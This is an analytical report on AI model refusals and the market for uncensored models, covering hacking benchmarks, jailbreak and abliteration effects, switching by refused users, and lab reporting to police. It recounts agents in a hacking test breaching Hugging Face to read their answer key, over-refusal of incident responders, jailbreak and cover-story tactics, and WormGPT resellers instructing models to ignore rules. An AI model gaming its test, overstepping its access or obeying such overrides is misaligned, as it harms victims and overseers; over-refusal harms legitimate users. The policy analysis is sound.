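A perfect model scores 1, and a model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0. A crude rule that accepts every analysis and refuses everything else would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that, with 0.724, so its safeguards did about as well as a rule that ignores how dangerous a proof of concept is. The two closed models that accepted some proofs of concept did poorly at separating safe ones from risky ones, and Opus 4.8 refused the safe ones more often than the risky ones.

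Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.3 refused nothing, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five requests and MiMo refused ten. Each open model succeeded on about 100 of the 162 risky requests that the researchers could check automatically. To check an attack on a server, they planted a random secret on a vulnerable copy and on a repaired one, and counted a success only if the model's program retrieved the secret from the vulnerable copy but not the repaired one. The test does not show how many requests the five strictest models could have completed without their safeguards, so it measures willingness and provides little evidence of relative harm.

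Some of what the closed models refused would have been little use to an attacker. Anyone can download a working exploit for the PHP flaw from a public website, so refusing to write another one protects nobody. The results matter mainly because an attacker could make the same requests about a newly disclosed flaw.

The figures for Opus 5.5 may also overstate how often customers are refused, because the researchers counted a refusal whenever Anthropic's service switched a request to the weaker Opus 5, which might still have answered it.

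### Filters did most of the refusing

Deployment safeguards produced nearly all of the closed models' 5,614 refusals. The company's filter blocked the request or switched it to a weaker model in 5,586 cases, and the model itself declined in the other 28.

This does not make refusal training useless, because a filter that acts immediately leaves the model no chance to refuse. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate in 863 of 865 cases, and nobody knows how many of those requests the model would have declined without a filter. The result also helps explain why the open models look so different, since a developer's filters are not part of the weights. A host can install its own filter, and all ten of MiMo's refusals came from one at the company hosting it. That filter did not block the other 1,280 requests, which suggests it was not very strict.

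Filters on some of the older closed models acted too late. Opus 4.8 used almost 250,000 tokens on average before a refusal. In eight cases it had already written a working proof of concept or exploit and left it in its working folder, where a customer could have retrieved it. GPT-5.6 Terra did the same in four cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, used an average of only 262 tokens before a refusal.

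### Ordinary open models as substitutes

The researchers tested the developers' unmodified versions of the three open-weight models through OpenRouter, as any customer could. Abliteration sells uncensored versions of two of them, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the originals so rarely refuse requests like these that the editing makes almost no difference. A person whom Claude has refused can therefore get help from an ordinary host without needing an uncensored model.

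SaferAI found similar results with the older GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of the group's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give a better idea of what an uncensored version adds. The model refused most of thirty hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a browser exploit and stated no such purpose. Its refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose than on the work itself, and an attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose.

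GLM-5.3 also has some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. An uncensored GLM-5.3 therefore saves a hacker a little work in wording requests, which may be worth paying for if an automated agent has to send thousands of them without stopping.

Chinese open-weight models vary more in their willingness to answer biology questions. GLM-5.2 was more willing than the US models to answer CAISI's sensitive questions, but less willing than the other Chinese models tested. A user refused by a US model could probably find a model more willing than GLM-5.2 on the ordinary hosts.

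### Openly violent and criminal requests

Refusals are more common when a request is plainly violent. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes a pilot test of 27 models on questions based on real terrorist uses of AI. The group graded nearly 2,500 responses, of which 57% were full refusals and another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

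Two of the 27 were open-weight models modified to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a similar contrast among 2025 models, using prompts about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the unsafe requests and modified ones with 74.1%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, were as compliant as others with 70 billion.

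Most of the 27 models were open-weight, so the 57% is not a refusal rate for frontier models. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from Mistral ranked lowest. Who made a model mattered more than whether it was open or closed, unlike in the hacking results. The results probably differ because a question about mass killing looks dangerous to any developer, while a request for an exploit looks much like ordinary programming.

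The pilot also tested the models under conditions that made refusing easy. It used single questions in English, with no follow-ups, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the group's list. A real user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question and try again. Across the pilot, presenting a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42% with no change to its technical content. The models were also inconsistent across topics, refusing about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting a gun.

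Closed models also answer some harmful requests. In a separate test of chatbots on planning public violence, reported by Gizmodo, Claude did best but refused to give actionable help in only 49 of 72 cases. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone refused by one frontier model may therefore get an answer from another frontier lab's model.

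In the violence test, a tester asked Claude for the best places in Dublin to buy a fixed-blade knife. A cook or an angler might ask the same question, but Claude refused because this tester had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the layout of a particular school. Tests that use single questions cannot measure refusals that depend on earlier messages. If a user moves to another service after such a refusal, the new model receives only the question about knives, without the earlier messages.

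### When the refused request is legitimate

*Over-refusal* means declining requests that are safe or legitimate. The best-known example comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which were taking a hacking test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how they uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials there. They then reached the production database and read the answer key to their test.

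Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. To find out what the agents had done, the security team wanted an AI model to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. The first models they tried, Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes this to guardrails that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the credentials in the log inside the company, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

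Hugging Face drew a more cautious lesson than Andrew Ng did in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised choosing and testing a model before an attack. Hugging Face had the chips and engineers to run a large model at short notice, so the refusal probably did it fairly little harm. A smaller firm would have had to send a log containing its own passwords to a host it had never vetted, or work without a model's help. Refusing members of the public could not have prevented this attack, because it started inside a frontier lab.

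It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 is that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Gizmodo reported many customer complaints and *CyberDualEval* found that 28% to 62% of safe requests were refused. These findings can all be true because most people's sessions have nothing to do with security or biology. Nearly all of a lab's customers may never notice a filter that makes the model close to useless for a security engineer.

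### Trusted-access programmes

Anthropic responded to the complaints about biology partly by retraining its classifier in August. Anthropic and OpenAI also run *trusted-access programmes*, which give vetted users a model with fewer refusals. Anthropic's first large one was Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April. Its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

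Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI also makes organisations register to use its models that are best at building exploits.

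Z.ai briefly restricted access to GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use the model at first, in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, which let others use the model without being vetted.

Programmes for organisations leave out many people, such as freelance testers, students and hobbyist bug hunters, who may have no organisation to apply through. A scheme for security and biomedical research also doesn't help a novelist or a trust-and-safety team that needs examples of harassment. The need for access can also arise at short notice. Hugging Face's defenders were already investigating a live intrusion when they learned that Claude would not process their log, which was a bad time to start an application.

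Checking who users are solves a problem that the wording of a request cannot. Saebo and colleagues took 50 of their tasks and added a few sentences in which the user claimed to be a student, a security engineer, a hired tester or a researcher running a benchmark. Three of the five models tested behaved much as before. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but explaining the job made it less likely to accept safe ones. It accepted 53.4% of safe requests when the user gave no explanation and between 37.0% and 50.7% when the user gave one.

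Anyone can type such an explanation, so a lab that accepts it will also give attackers access. If the lab ignores it, it has to treat a hospital's security team like any unknown user. Vetting gives the lab information that is much harder for an attacker to fake.

### Would better-aimed refusals shrink the uncensored market?

One improvement that looks easy would be for Anthropic to let Opus 5.5 accept requests for analysis as readily as GPT-6 Astra does. Opus 5.5 would then accept about 200 more of the 430 requests without having to accept any of the risky ones.

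That would carry some risk, because in these requests the model has to find a flaw in the code without being told what it is, and an attacker would want that help too. *CyberDualEval* counts all analysis as safe by definition. But the open models already succeed on 62% to 68% of the safe requests that the researchers could check, so blocking analysis does little to hinder an attacker who knows about those models. The case for blocking is better when a lab's strongest model can find flaws that no open model can.

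Sorting the proofs of concept would be harder, because even experts disagree about which ones are dangerous. Two experts agree with each other 82.4% of the time. If a filter matched the experts' final labels at that rate, and was equally accurate on safe and risky proofs of concept, it would accept about 129 of the 157 safe ones and about 48 of the 273 risky ones. A lab that now refuses all of them would have to decide whether the benefit of providing the 129 justifies the risk of providing the 48. Providing them looks more justified the more readily open models supply the same 48, and less justified if the lab's model would produce them much more reliably.

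The August retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier suggests that filters can become more accurate without such a tradeoff. But few of the people who would benefit are likely to be customers of an uncensored brand. Someone who comes to Venice for role-play or privacy won't leave because Claude refuses fewer requests to read code. Abliteration markets itself to professionals who attack systems with permission, and they need working exploits, which even a perfectly accurate filter would refuse to the general public. Better filters would mostly win back programmers and scientists with harmless questions. These users can already get answers from ordinary open models, as Hugging Face did, so frontier labs would take the business mainly from ordinary hosts.

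Wider trusted access would probably hurt the uncensored sellers more. If a freelance tester could pass an identity check and get a model like Mythos 5.2 the same day, they would have much less reason to pay Abliteration for an edited GLM-5.3. Attackers would gain only if they also passed the check or took over the account of someone who had.

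## Whether people who are refused go elsewhere

No published study seems to track what people do on other services after one refuses them. A lab can see that a user stopped writing but not where they went, and Abliteration by default keeps no prompts that would show why a new customer came. Estimates of how often refused users switch services therefore rest on indirect evidence, mostly about people who meant no harm or offenders who were caught.

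### The minutes after a refusal

*RAW* comes closest to measuring this directly. It relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer it. Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics compared conversations that began with similar risky prompts on two public chat sites and checked whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 samples large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

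Most of the people who carried on still wanted the same thing. Of their non-blank replies, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics such as persona play or threats. In the sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. These made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused to produce.

The 13 samples contain about 22,000 refused conversations, and the user sent another message in 3,046 of them, or roughly one in seven. If a refusal lowers the share of users who continue by at most 17 percentage points, most of those who stopped would have left after an answer too. Many users of these sites are enthusiasts testing what a model will do, so the figures may not hold for ordinary customers.

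*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a British survey of 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About 58% said a chatbot had never refused them anything. Among those who had met a refusal, about two-thirds had tried at least once to get the answer anyway. Their reasons were split about evenly among wanting the information, entertainment, and curiosity about the limits.

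Fewer than 5% of survey respondents used only one assistant. Nearly everyone used ChatGPT, and 36% also used Microsoft's Copilot. A regular user who gives up on one chatbot can therefore try another without finding or paying for anything new, and that one will usually be a mainstream product that also refuses some requests.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) interviewed people whom chatbots had refused while they were looking for mental-health support. One decided afterwards that ChatGPT had been right to send him to professional help. Another accepted the refusal but "still felt like nobody could help me". In one of the few documented switches, a third moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave some guidance but "couldn't go as deep as I wanted".

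It is much easier to find people who complain about refusals than people who switch to another assistant because of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed people who use AI assistants, and 26 of the 170 answers about frustrations concerned censorship, mostly by ChatGPT and Claude. Censorship was the second most common complaint, after false statements by the models. But Pouladian, the investor who published an essay about Claude's biology filter, complained and kept using Claude.

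### What offenders are known to use

Tech Against Terrorism links the 30-odd plots and attacks in its tracker to more than 70 deaths. Its total of at least 11 AI tools doesn't show how many were mainstream, but some individual cases did involve mainstream tools. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists an Israeli 16-year-old charged in 2025 with an attempted attack after consulting ChatGPT. Finnish court records describe another 16-year-old who used ChatGPT to research a stabbing, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. By contrast, the claim in a pro-ISIS chat room about an "uncensored" AI is unconfirmed.

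The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to design explosives, repair weapons and review attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. None of these services is sold as uncensored.

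Boko Haram probably had enough support to run an uncensored model. Both of its main factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people each, and contacts in Islamic State supplied training, encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that the laptops also had VPN software, which hides a user's location. But former members called refusals manageable. When a chatbot refused, they gave it a cover story, asked their trainers for help or changed accounts. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that they also took the question to a different mainstream chatbot.

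That last habit counts as switching, though it didn't involve an uncensored model. If one chatbot refused, the group could probably persuade another to answer, and some take little persuading. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots in conversations about planning violence, and eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, the two worst were Perplexity, which helped in 100% of its responses, and Meta AI, which helped in 97%.

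These cases could mean that offenders seldom bother with uncensored models, which would support the friction view. They could equally mean that mainstream refusals have been too weak to make anyone leave, since a plotter who gets an answer from ChatGPT on the second attempt has no reason to look for Venice. In the formula for harm prevented, *r*, the share of attempts on which the refusal holds, would then be low, and the cases could not be used to estimate *s*, the share of users who switch once it does hold. The second reading fits the Boko Haram accounts better, because the interviewees said they got past the refusals. But most of the use they described dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since.

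Known cases also skew toward mainstream tools because ChatGPT conversations are stored on a company's servers, and police can request them. A model run on a home computer leaves evidence only on that computer, and a host that keeps no prompts has none to hand over. Court cases also lag by months or years, so those now public are little evidence of what plotters have done since Abliteration put a large uncensored model online in August.

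Some people who are refused will search the web instead of trying another model. Experts quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* point out that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making information elsewhere on the internet. A web search may be as useful as a chatbot for finding a simple fact but much less useful for working out why a device failed, so its relative harm depends on what the person needs.

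### Why criminals still want frontier models

The sites that Lin and colleagues studied suggest that people who pay for an AI service advertised as uncensored care about more than the lack of censorship. Of the 52 web applications that ran on at least one uncensored model, 37 also offered ordinary or closed models such as GPT-4o. Muah.AI, the erotic role-play site, ran its basic service on two old Dolphin models under different names. Its more expensive memberships, which cost up to $99.99 a month, unlocked GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

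Lin and colleagues found the same preference in these applications' pricing. Users had to pay for 87% of the closed models but only 59% of the uncensored ones. Closed models cost the operators more, which explains some of the difference. Even so, customers who came to avoid refusals evidently also wanted quality and would pay extra for it.

Criminal sellers also resell mainstream models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two products sold under the name WormGPT. One passed its customers' prompts to Grok, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The sellers had mainly added instructions telling the model to ignore its rules. A reseller who does this doesn't need its own chips and gets a better model each time the developer releases one.

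Others steal access to frontier models. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud passwords to run Claude and other models at the victims' expense, apparently to resell the access. It estimated that one victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. For the thief, this is cheaper than subscribing to an uncensored model, and if the lab bans the account, it is the victim who loses it.

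The labs' threat reports describe many criminals who kept using the labs' models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one of them had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The hacker in Addis Ababa later did something similar with Claude and GPT-5.2. But a lab can report only on its own users. If a gang moves to GLM-5.3 on rented chips, it drops out of Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic might attribute the decline in misuse it sees to better safeguards.

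Forum posts should be a better place to look for the people who left. Lin and colleagues gathered 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 about uncensored models. That proportion doesn't measure how popular the models are, because the 16,106 seem to be everything that a search for model names turned up, including posts unrelated to AI.

Nearly all this evidence is from before June 2026, when GLM-5.2 came out and, in Saxe's view, ended attackers' dependence on frontier accounts. Until then, a criminal who left Claude had to accept a much weaker model. The record shows that skilled criminals went to considerable trouble to get the best model available. They wanted capability rather than a particular brand, so there is little reason to expect them to stay now that an open model can build a browser exploit.

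### When a large service changes its rules

The best natural experiment came when a mainstream service suddenly started allowing, rather than refusing, what only specialist websites had sold. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to put them in a bikini or remove most of their clothes. Websites known as nudifiers had offered this for years. X limited the feature in January after an international outcry.

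The researcher Genevieve Oh counted the images Grok posted over 24 hours in early January. About 6,700 an hour were sexualised, while the five leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour. Even if each site averaged 79, the five together produced about 400 an hour, or one-seventeenth of Grok's output. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced roughly 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

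Most people who used Grok to make these pictures had apparently never bothered to use a nudifier, so Grok seems to have done more than take over the nudifiers' customers. These users correspond to 1 − *s* in the formula, the share of people whom a refusal stops even though a substitute exists. On this evidence, that share could be a large majority.

The comparison probably undercounts images from nudifier sites, because their customers don't usually publish what they make. A 2025 investigation by the publication Indicator found that 85 such sites had a combined 18.5 million or so visitors a month. At 3 million images in 11 days, Grok would have made about 8 million in a month. If half of the sites' visitors made one picture each, the sites were already producing more than Grok. Even then, Grok would have nearly doubled the total within days if the sites kept their customers, but nobody seems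 to have measured whether they did.

Besides complying with requests, Grok was free, worked as a reply to the victim's own post, and gave the result an audience. Some people joined in because others were doing it, and they wouldn't have asked a private chatbot for the same picture. So the episode is good evidence about casual cruelty but weak evidence about crimes like fraud, where the offender wants money rather than an audience.

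Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 provides cruder evidence. OpenAI blocked access from the country for about four weeks after the Italian data-protection authority objected to the service. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers' work on GitHub. In their early analysis, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around blocks rose. A later version with many more programmers found mixed effects on output, so the drop of a half is doubtful. The rise in evasion is unsurprising, since a VPN takes minutes to install.

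The Italians who used VPNs were getting back to ChatGPT itself, which had few good rivals at the time. A VPN does not get around a refusal, because the model refuses in every country. The episode shows that lawful users who need a tool every day will put up with some inconvenience to get it back, but it is weak evidence about people who want just one answer.

Companion apps ought to be good evidence on whether refused users go elsewhere, since their users return every day and notice any change. Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Its users were distraught, and the company restored the feature for existing customers the following month. No figures seem to exist on how many users had left by then or where they went.

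Attachment to a particular model may keep some people from switching to another after a refusal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The lack of an equivalent alternative made up 17% of the reasons people gave. People who campaign to keep a model are the least likely to have found a replacement, so the figure can't be applied to users in general. It does suggest that people who use a model for companionship may not accept an unfamiliar one as a substitute just because it is uncensored.

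### Age checks and banned forums

Researchers have measured switching more carefully for pornography. Since 2023 many American states have required adult sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub complied in Louisiana, and its owner, Aylo, said traffic there fell by about 80% because people had moved to sites that ignored the law, a claim Aylo had an obvious interest in making.

David Lang and colleagues tested the claim with Google search data from states that passed such laws. Three months later, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by about half. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by nearly half, and searches for VPNs by almost a quarter. The two sites started from different search volumes, so subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't give the net change. The researchers concluded that many people had moved elsewhere and that total use had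 probably gone down somewhat.

Many visitors switched to avoid a small obstacle, but the conditions for switching were ideal. The other site was free, easy to find with a search and just as good, so the relative harm was close to 1. Most visitors were also regulars who already knew the alternatives. Someone refused by Claude has to find a model that will answer, may have to pay for it, and often has to accept worse help. For most requests, then, the switching rate for pornography is probably closer to an upper limit than to an average. Erotic role-play is the exception, because it has much the same kind of customer and plenty of sites offer it.

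A study of banned Reddit forums is more useful for thinking about harm. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities, Donald Trump supporters and "incels", that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. The new sites had much less activity and fewer newcomers. But the language of the Trump supporters who moved became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation.

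That migration looks like a success for Reddit if users are simply counted, but less so if they are weighted by the harm they might do, because the users who followed their forum to a new site were the most committed. The people who go elsewhere after a refusal could easily be the most committed too.

The analogy fails in one important way, because a forum becomes less useful to its remaining members when most of the others leave. An uncensored model works equally well however many customers it has, as long as someone pays for the chips.

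### Four kinds of user

*The impulsive user* acts in anger or distress and should be the least likely to go elsewhere after a refusal, because the moment may pass. When Britain replaced its poisonous household gas in the 1960s and 1970s, the national suicide rate fell by about a third, because most people who would have used gas did not turn to another method. The Grok case is similar, in that very many people did on a whim what they had not bothered to seek out before.

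An angry teenager whom Claude refuses is unlikely to go looking for an inference provider but may well paste the same question into another chatbot already on their phone, such as Meta AI. For people like this, Claude's refusal is much more useful if the other mainstream chatbots refuse too. The uncensored market matters less to them, at least while using it takes a search and a payment card. OpenRouter's free offer of Venice's model shows how easily the need for a card can disappear.

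*The casual offender* has a purpose and some patience but no special skill. This might be a small-time fraudster, someone making fake nudes of a colleague, or a 16-year-old reading about knives over several weeks. There is the least evidence about this group. These people use the tools most readily available to them. The known cases involve ChatGPT, and the attacker who drove a truck into a New Orleans crowd on New Year's Day 2025 also relied on consumer products. He scouted the area with smart glasses and rented the electric truck through a peer-to-peer service, according to Broekaret and Clarke.

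Uncensored models used to be out of reach for casual offenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. A hosted service removes the need for skill, and a refusal that users can't get around gives them an incentive. The switching rate is therefore most likely to have risen this year among casual offenders, and it should keep rising as the services advertise. The applications that 10a Labs counted also followed ease of access.

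Skilled criminals make the same kind of request repeatedly, so even a small chance of leaving after each refusal adds up. Finding and testing a new model may take an afternoon, but they only have to do it once. Suppose each refusal gives a person a 5% chance of deciding to leave for good, and that the chances are independent. After 50 refusals over a working month, the chance of having left is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

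A professional will often try a jailbreak or a stolen account first, since the frontier model is still better. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the job. Someone who writes scam emails gains almost nothing from the best model and might as well switch immediately. A ransomware gang that wants an agent to work through a well-defended network may keep a stolen Claude account for the hard parts and run an open model for the rest. Professionals switch at a high rate when they can't get around refusals, and how much they lose by switching depends on the capability gap between the models.

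An organised group hardly switches models in the ordinary sense, because it uses several from the start. In Boko Haram, ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and passed their questions up to a commander or an AI team. One trained person who knows which model will answer is then enough for the whole faction. Refusals may turn away nine members out of ten and still fail completely if the tenth shares what he finds. For planning purposes, a lab should assume that such a group will take every refused request elsewhere, and ask how much worse the help is there.

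The group's size makes it easier for the lab to detect than a lone user with a single question, because each new account, payment and suspicious prompt is another chance to notice it. The lab loses those chances if the group runs a model on its own machines. Nothing the former members have described suggests that the group had done this by 2024, but with GLM-5.3 available, it would be surprising if no such group had considered it.

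These four kinds of user are points on a scale, and people move along it. A bored teenager can become a professional fraudster, and a well-timed refusal might prevent that or might lead him to Abliteration. The mix of users also varies by request. Requests to undress a classmate in an image come mostly from the first two kinds, and requests for a working exploit against a company's mail server come mostly from the last two.

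### How refusals feed the alternatives

Frontier labs' refusals help create the uncensored substitutes, whose supply the discussion so far has treated as fixed. If frontier models refused less, some customers of uncensored services would have no reason to pay for them, and the uncensored market would shrink.

How often people switch services after one kind of request is refused therefore depends on which other kinds labs refuse. Suppose an uncensored host has 10,000 customers, of whom 8,000 want erotica, 1,900 want security work and 100 intend serious harm. If the frontier labs began to allow adult fiction and most of the 8,000 left, the host might have to raise its prices or close. The 100 would then find it harder to get access to an uncensored model, even though no lab had changed how it answers questions about weapons.

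Looser rules on fiction at frontier labs would probably have a modest effect. Role-play runs well on small models, so losing role-play customers would hurt hosts of 24-billion-parameter models much more than hosts of GLM-5.3. The large models depend more on security firms and developers, and looser rules on fiction would not win them back.

A smaller market for uncensored models would mostly remove conveniences such as free trials, monthly plans and advertisements aimed at people who have just been refused. Impulsive users and casual offenders, unlike professionals, depend on these conveniences. Relaxing the refusals that protect nobody could therefore make the remaining ones more effective against these two groups, on whom they already work best, while doing almost nothing to stop a ransomware gang.

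## Whether the sellers can be monitored or restrained

When a frontier lab refuses a request, it has a record of the request. The lab can close the account, look for the user's other accounts and, in serious cases, call the police. It loses those options when the user moves to a host that stores no prompts. But a host is a company with a bank and suppliers, so governments can pressure it in ways that don't work on a model file on someone's laptop.

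### What labs do with their records

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of planned violence. Software scans conversations, and trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. After a serious breach of the rules, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target or a date. It does not report people who threaten to harm only themselves, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026).

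Anthropic's privacy policy, quoted in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), lets the company share personal data with the police when it believes this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The policy is wider than OpenAI's rule because the harm need not be imminent, but it does not require Anthropic to report.

In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described where he would wait for her, and later threatened her family. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Detectives compared them with the abusive texts she had saved and arrested him in May. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received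 eight years' probation. The woman knew he was harassing her, but he had told ChatGPT that she didn't know about the threats.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The police in Florida also saw only one side of the conversation. The objection is reasonable, because the replies might show that a user was writing fiction or that the model was encouraging him.

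Anthropic reported a conversation in September in which another Florida resident allegedly said she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and, the next day, that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home. She told them she uses AI like a "diary", and she now faces a felony charge.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September. It says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but hasn't published how many led to an arrest or how many were false alarms. The people in the known cases told a chatbot things that a careful plotter would keep to himself, so the cases mostly show that labs can catch careless people. The hacker in Addis Ababa described his work more guardedly and kept going for more than 1,000 sessions.

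Bans do less against fraud. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts used to write advertisements for a fake dating service, which was probably defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Its operators could presumably have written the same advertisements with a small open-weight model the next day.

An investigation can achieve more than a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how social-media posts written with ChatGPT led OpenAI's staff to a fake think tank with copied academic papers and an index favorable to Russia. OpenAI published the think tank's name, which also warned other companies. The campaign had reached few people, so exposing it probably prevented little harm. A host that stored no prompts would have had no posts from which to start the investigation.

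Most of the reports OpenAI makes concern the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, though OpenAI notes that several reports may concern the same person. The reports, which can include information about the user, go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards them to the police.

### What a host without records can hand over

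Governments also ask labs for information. In the first half of 2026 they sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. A host that stores no prompts can't answer a request for past conversations. Abliteration could supply billing data and perhaps the name on a payment card, but not what a suspect asked.

No general US law requires an online service to keep its customers' messages, and an order to preserve evidence can only protect records that exist. American online services must report child sexual abuse material they know about, but they don't have to look for it, so a host that never examines its traffic will seldom have anything to report. Not storing or examining messages also protects a patient asking about an embarrassing illness. Requiring every host to store prompts would expose that patient along with the criminals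 and create the central store of secrets that Venice's founders warn about.

A host can still screen requests without storing them, by using a classifier to check each prompt and block the dangerous ones. Abliteration probably does something like this for child sexual abuse. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and practical guidance for developers, so a small company that wants to screen does not have to start from scratch. End-to-end encryption, which Venice offers with certain models, makes screening much harder because it is meant to prevent the company from reading prompts.

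### Hosts compared with files

Hosted services can be vulnerable to lawsuits. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of the most visited websites that make fake nude pictures, and within about a year, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California. When someone downloads a model, there is no operator to sue. That person can run the model offline on a laptop for years, and the police may learn of it only if they seize the machine.

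The lawsuit did not end the trade, since Indicator's 2025 investigation found 85 such sites. The suit also had a firmer legal basis than a case against Venice or Abliteration would have. Making sexual images of people without their consent can itself be illegal, while selling access to a text model that answers nearly everything is generally lawful in the United States.

### Repositories and code sites

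Hugging Face could already remove most uncensored models under its own rules. Its content policy, archived by ConductAtlas as *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and removing a model's refusals raises that risk. Another clause, also archived by ConductAtlas, lets the company act against content outside its listed categories.

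In practice, Hugging Face removes a few models and leaves thousands. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking. Another stripped version from the same uploader stayed on the site, though users must accept conditions to access it. The company did not explain the difference, but the reason may have been the name, which an uploader can easily change. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when a journalist sent the company links to models for making deepfake pornography, it again removed only some of them.

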